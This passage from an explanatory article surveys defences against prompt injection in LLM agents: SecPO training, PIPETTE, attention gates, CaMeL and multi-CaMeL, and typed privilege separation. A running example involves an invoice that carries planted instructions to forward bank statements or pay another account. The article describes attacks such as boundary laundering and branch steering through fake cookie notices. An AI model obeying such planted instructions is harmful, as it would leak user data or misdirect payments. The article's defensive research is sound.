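Suppose the new model is equally likely to give either answer, so r is 1. If the original model's odds are 1 to 99 on the poisoned text and a million to 1 on the clean text, the strength is 0.39 with the old formula and 0.80 with the new one.

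The other problem was that Meta-SecAlign trained on weak attacks. Chen and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the attacks improve along with the model. For each training example, an attacking model writes eight planted instructions per round, and a third model scores how far the model being trained followed each one. The next round starts from the best instruction. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model being trained learns from the best attack. Training a model with eight billion weights this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. The researchers then reused the attacks to train Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than three times as large.

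| Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDojo | No security training | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Tasks lost to an attacker with 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

The 8.8% is 7 of 80 tasks. This is a large improvement with no measurable loss of usefulness, and the test used a different attack from the one used in training. But the test attack was a general-purpose search method that existed before SecPO, so someone who studies this defence may succeed more often.

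The instruction to pay a different account is probably more dangerous for Maria than the one about her bank statements, because it resembles the task she set. On another benchmark, fixed attacks on the SecPO model succeeded 7.6% of the time overall, but 12.3% of the time when they concerned the same subject as the user's request. This kind of training doesn't address the false amount, because the model has learned to treat the invoice as information and will repeat its claim that Maria owes €4,000.

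### Did training on more attacks make agents easier to hijack?

In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks "came out easier to hijack" in three of four tests. The finding, from He and colleagues, is narrower than it sounds.

The researchers used two automated tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on small models, and then trained each model on one collection or the other. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded in 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. They then tried three new attacks on each retrained model in 40 tasks and counted the tasks in which the most successful attack worked.

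| Model and type of training | Lost after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Lost after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation of good answers | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good answers | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models. The comparison is between the two collections rather than between trained and untrained models. According to Zorz, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so both sets of training made that model much harder to hijack. Only one of the four differences is larger than two tasks.

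The variety of attacks may still matter more than their number. He and colleagues think that a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, keeps reusing it in different words. They tested this by extracting the strategies behind each tool's collection of attacks and asking a language model to rate how well those strategies explained attacks from other sources. For both tools, the scores stopped rising early in the collection process. This helps explain why thousands of extra attacks add little protection, but not why they would leave a model worse off.

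PIPETTE, their own system, pays its attacking model an extra reward of

success × (1 − E),

where success is 1 or 0 and E, between 0 and 1, is how well known strategies explain the new attack. An old trick in new words therefore earns almost nothing. With the resulting attacks and a more precise form of training, the three models that faced the adaptive attacks lost at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

In the experiments, careless training also made a model much less useful. Without any attack, Llama-8B completed 40% of its tasks before training and about 16% after learning to imitate good answers. This may partly explain its low attack rates in the table, since an agent that rarely completes tasks will also rarely complete an attacker's. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of its tasks after training with PIPETTE, slightly more than the 62% before training.

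### Labelling the text inside the network

Models judge who wrote a text more by its style than by its markers. To address this, a developer can have ordinary software label each token with its source and give the network that label separately from the text, so that no wording can forge it. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to control the model's attention.

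Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted average of the text. Shilov and colleagues add gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the head and on the labels. If token j has the attention score sⱼ and the gate gⱼ, its share of the attention becomes

gⱼ exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ gᵣ exp(sᵣ).

Suppose in one head, exp(s) adds up to 4 for Maria's request and 6 for the planted instruction, so the instruction gets 60% of the attention. If a gate multiplies trusted text by 1 and outside text by 0.1, the totals become 4 and 0.6, and the instruction's share falls to 13%. Another head may keep its gate open to outside text so the model can still read the amount on the invoice.

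Training adjusts only the gates, not the original weights. For gpt-oss-20b, that means adjusting 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. OpenAI had already trained this model to follow an instruction hierarchy, and fixed attacks from the benchmark in the table never worked on it. The results were very different when Shilov and colleagues trained attacking models with RL-Hammer.

| Highest attack success rate | Original | With SecAlign | With gates |
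|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The low figures for the gated models may slightly overstate how well the defence works. RL-Hammer learns from successful attacks, and it had so few against the gated gpt-oss-20b that it hardly improved. The most successful attacks on that model came from an attacker trained against the SecAlign version.

An attacker with access to the weights could still break the gated model in half of the test cases, but needed about three times as much computation as for the original model. On difficult exam questions with five worked examples in the prompt, the gated gpt-oss-20b scored 67%, compared with 68% for the original and 59% with SecAlign. ASIDE, an alternative architecture that rotates the vectors of outside text, was much less practical. The model with ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks because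 it rarely produced usable tool calls.

The gates would make both planted instructions on Maria's invoice less likely to work, but they would not stop the false amount, because the assistant has to read the invoice to pay it.

### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the mail

If the model that decides what to do never sees the invoice, no wording on the invoice can change its decision. This is the idea behind CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

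CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs programs. The planning model sees only Maria's request and descriptions of the tools. It uses these to write a complete plan in a restricted version of the programming language Python. A simple plan for the invoice could have three lines.

| Line of the plan | What the interpreter does | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
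| `mail = find_email("invoice")` | Fetches the plumber's email | From outside |
| `bill = read(mail, "account, amount")` | Gives the email to the reading model, which fills in the two fields | From outside |
| `pay(bill.account, bill.amount)` | Checks the security rules, then pays or refuses | |

The reading model, called the quarantined model in CaMeL, has no tools. It can be redirected as easily as any other model, but it can only fill in the two fields. The planning model refers to these fields by name, as `bill.account` and `bill.amount`, and never receives their values, which the interpreter inserts later.

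The planted instruction about the bank statements therefore fails however the attacker words it, because no step in the plan forwards mail. Outside data can influence which of the planned steps the system takes, but it can't add a new one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

The instruction to pay a different account can still succeed if it makes the reading model put the wrong number in the first field. CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits their restrictions. If Maria had asked for a €20 tip on top of the bill, the total would still be labelled as coming from outside.

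Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that the operator has written. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that forbids the system from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This stops the false account number and the false amount as well, but it also stops the genuine invoice, because its details come from an email too.

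According to TechSpot, the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm a risky action. Maria would then see the account and the amount, and would have to notice that €4,000 is too much. If the assistant took the account number from a list of suppliers she had approved, she would only need to check the amount.

Nikolaou and colleagues also examine the plan before any of it runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model gets a description of the problem and can write a better plan, for example one with an approval step. The method treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

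### What can still go wrong

The labels matter even when the plan is fixed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a system with two models but no labels. In that system, a planted instruction can't add a tool call, but it can make the reading model copy private notes into a reply that was already planned. If labels mark the notes as private, the interpreter blocks the reply.

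Labels can miss indirect influence. If the plan is to pay the invoice if it is due this week and otherwise set a reminder, a false due date determines whether Maria pays, even if no value from the invoice goes into the payment. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks such conditions, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that the interpreter misses some of them.

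Another gap appears when several agents work together. Suppose Maria's assistant reads the invoice and asks a separate payments agent to settle it, in a request that includes the plumber's text. The payments agent treats the request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the planted instruction as trusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In their demonstration, an instruction in a database made the system email job applicants' details to an outsider, even though every agent ran CaMeL.

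The multi-CaMeL defence sends the request and the data between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any request that contains text from a tool. The tests used five models and 949 attack cases for each, with all security rules switched off so that only the fixed plans gave protection.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
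| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every successful attack against CaMeL used boundary laundering. The attacks were fixed in advance, which is why GPT-5.5 could have an attack success rate of zero even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity. For the systems with CaMeL, the design is better evidence of security than the percentages, because an attacker who wants to add a step has to find a flaw in the software or a way to get outside text to a planning model. Maria could create the second opening herself by pasting the invoice into her request.

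### The price of planning blind

A plan made in advance can't cover everything. If the plumber's email says the bill is in an attachment, an ordinary assistant opens the attachment, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if the planning model included that step in the plan.

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest. Better models seem to write plans that anticipate more, so these losses may keep shrinking as models improve.

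Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The average plan grew to 213 lines with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo's tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

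These agents are also harder to protect with rules. A rule can forbid payments to unknown accounts, but the same click can have different effects depending on what is on the screen. When Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. The agent's plan already included a branch for closing cookie notices, so the attacker only had to steer the agent into it, which the researchers call "branch steering".

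### Passing on numbers instead of sentences

An agent can't plan some tasks without knowing what the outside text contains. To repair software, for example, it has to know what the bug is. Jacob and colleagues therefore let the reading model send information back to the acting model, but only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, or choices from a list the designer wrote. They call this type-directed privilege separation.

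In their shopping agent, the reading model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The acting model compares products using these scores and never sees the reviews. In the bug-fixing agent, the acting model receives details such as the file, line number and type of bug. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, it can use these details to choose its next action. The designers also limit how many values it receives at once, because a long enough series of numbers could encode a sentence.

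Jacob and colleagues saw attacks on all three of their test agents drop to zero, but they treat false data as out of scope. In the invoice example, an attacker's account number would pass the type check because it is a whole number. A careful designer would restrict the recipient to Maria's saved suppliers, so that an attacker could at worst send the money to the wrong one. The amount can't be restricted to a list in this way, although the designer could set a maximum.

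This kind of restriction is a general strategy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, describes patterns that constrain agents to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" (discussed in Willison, 2025). The designer gives up some of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive, and gets a system whose worst behaviour is easier to predict. That seems worthwhile for paying invoices, but an assistant that has to handle any request Maria makes would lose much more.

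### The invoice under each defence

| Defence | Instruction to forward bank statements | Instruction to pay another account | False amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security training or gates | Usually fails | Usually fails | Succeeds |
| CaMeL without rules | Can't add the step | May succeed | Succeeds |
| CaMeL with a rule on payment details | Can't add the step | Blocked, or Maria decides | Blocked, or Maria decides |
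| Typed values and saved suppliers | Can't reach the acting model | Limited to saved suppliers | Succeeds up to any maximum |

Developers can combine these defences. In a CaMeL system, a reading model with SecPO training would be less likely to return the attacker's account number, and if it did, the fixed plan would still not change. It makes sense to use the restrictions for actions that would be very damaging or hard to undo, and to rely on training to reduce the mistakes that the restrictions still allow.

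### What developers say about a solution

According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI has publicly taken much the same view as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. This view fits the results for the 12 defences and Pant and colleagues' argument that training alone can't give a guarantee.

CaMeL doesn't contradict this view, because it leaves the models as easy to confuse as before. Its guarantee applies to the system around them, and holds only if the interpreter works correctly and outside text never reaches the planning model. That may be close enough to a solution for an assistant that pays known suppliers up to a fixed limit, but no comparable guarantee exists for an agent that must read a stranger's message and decide freely what to do about it.

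That leaves the false amount, which needs no planted instruction. Human bookkeepers pay forged invoices too, and careful companies check each bill against the original order first. An assistant could check the bill against the plumber's quote if Maria had kept the quote somewhere the attacker couldn't change it.
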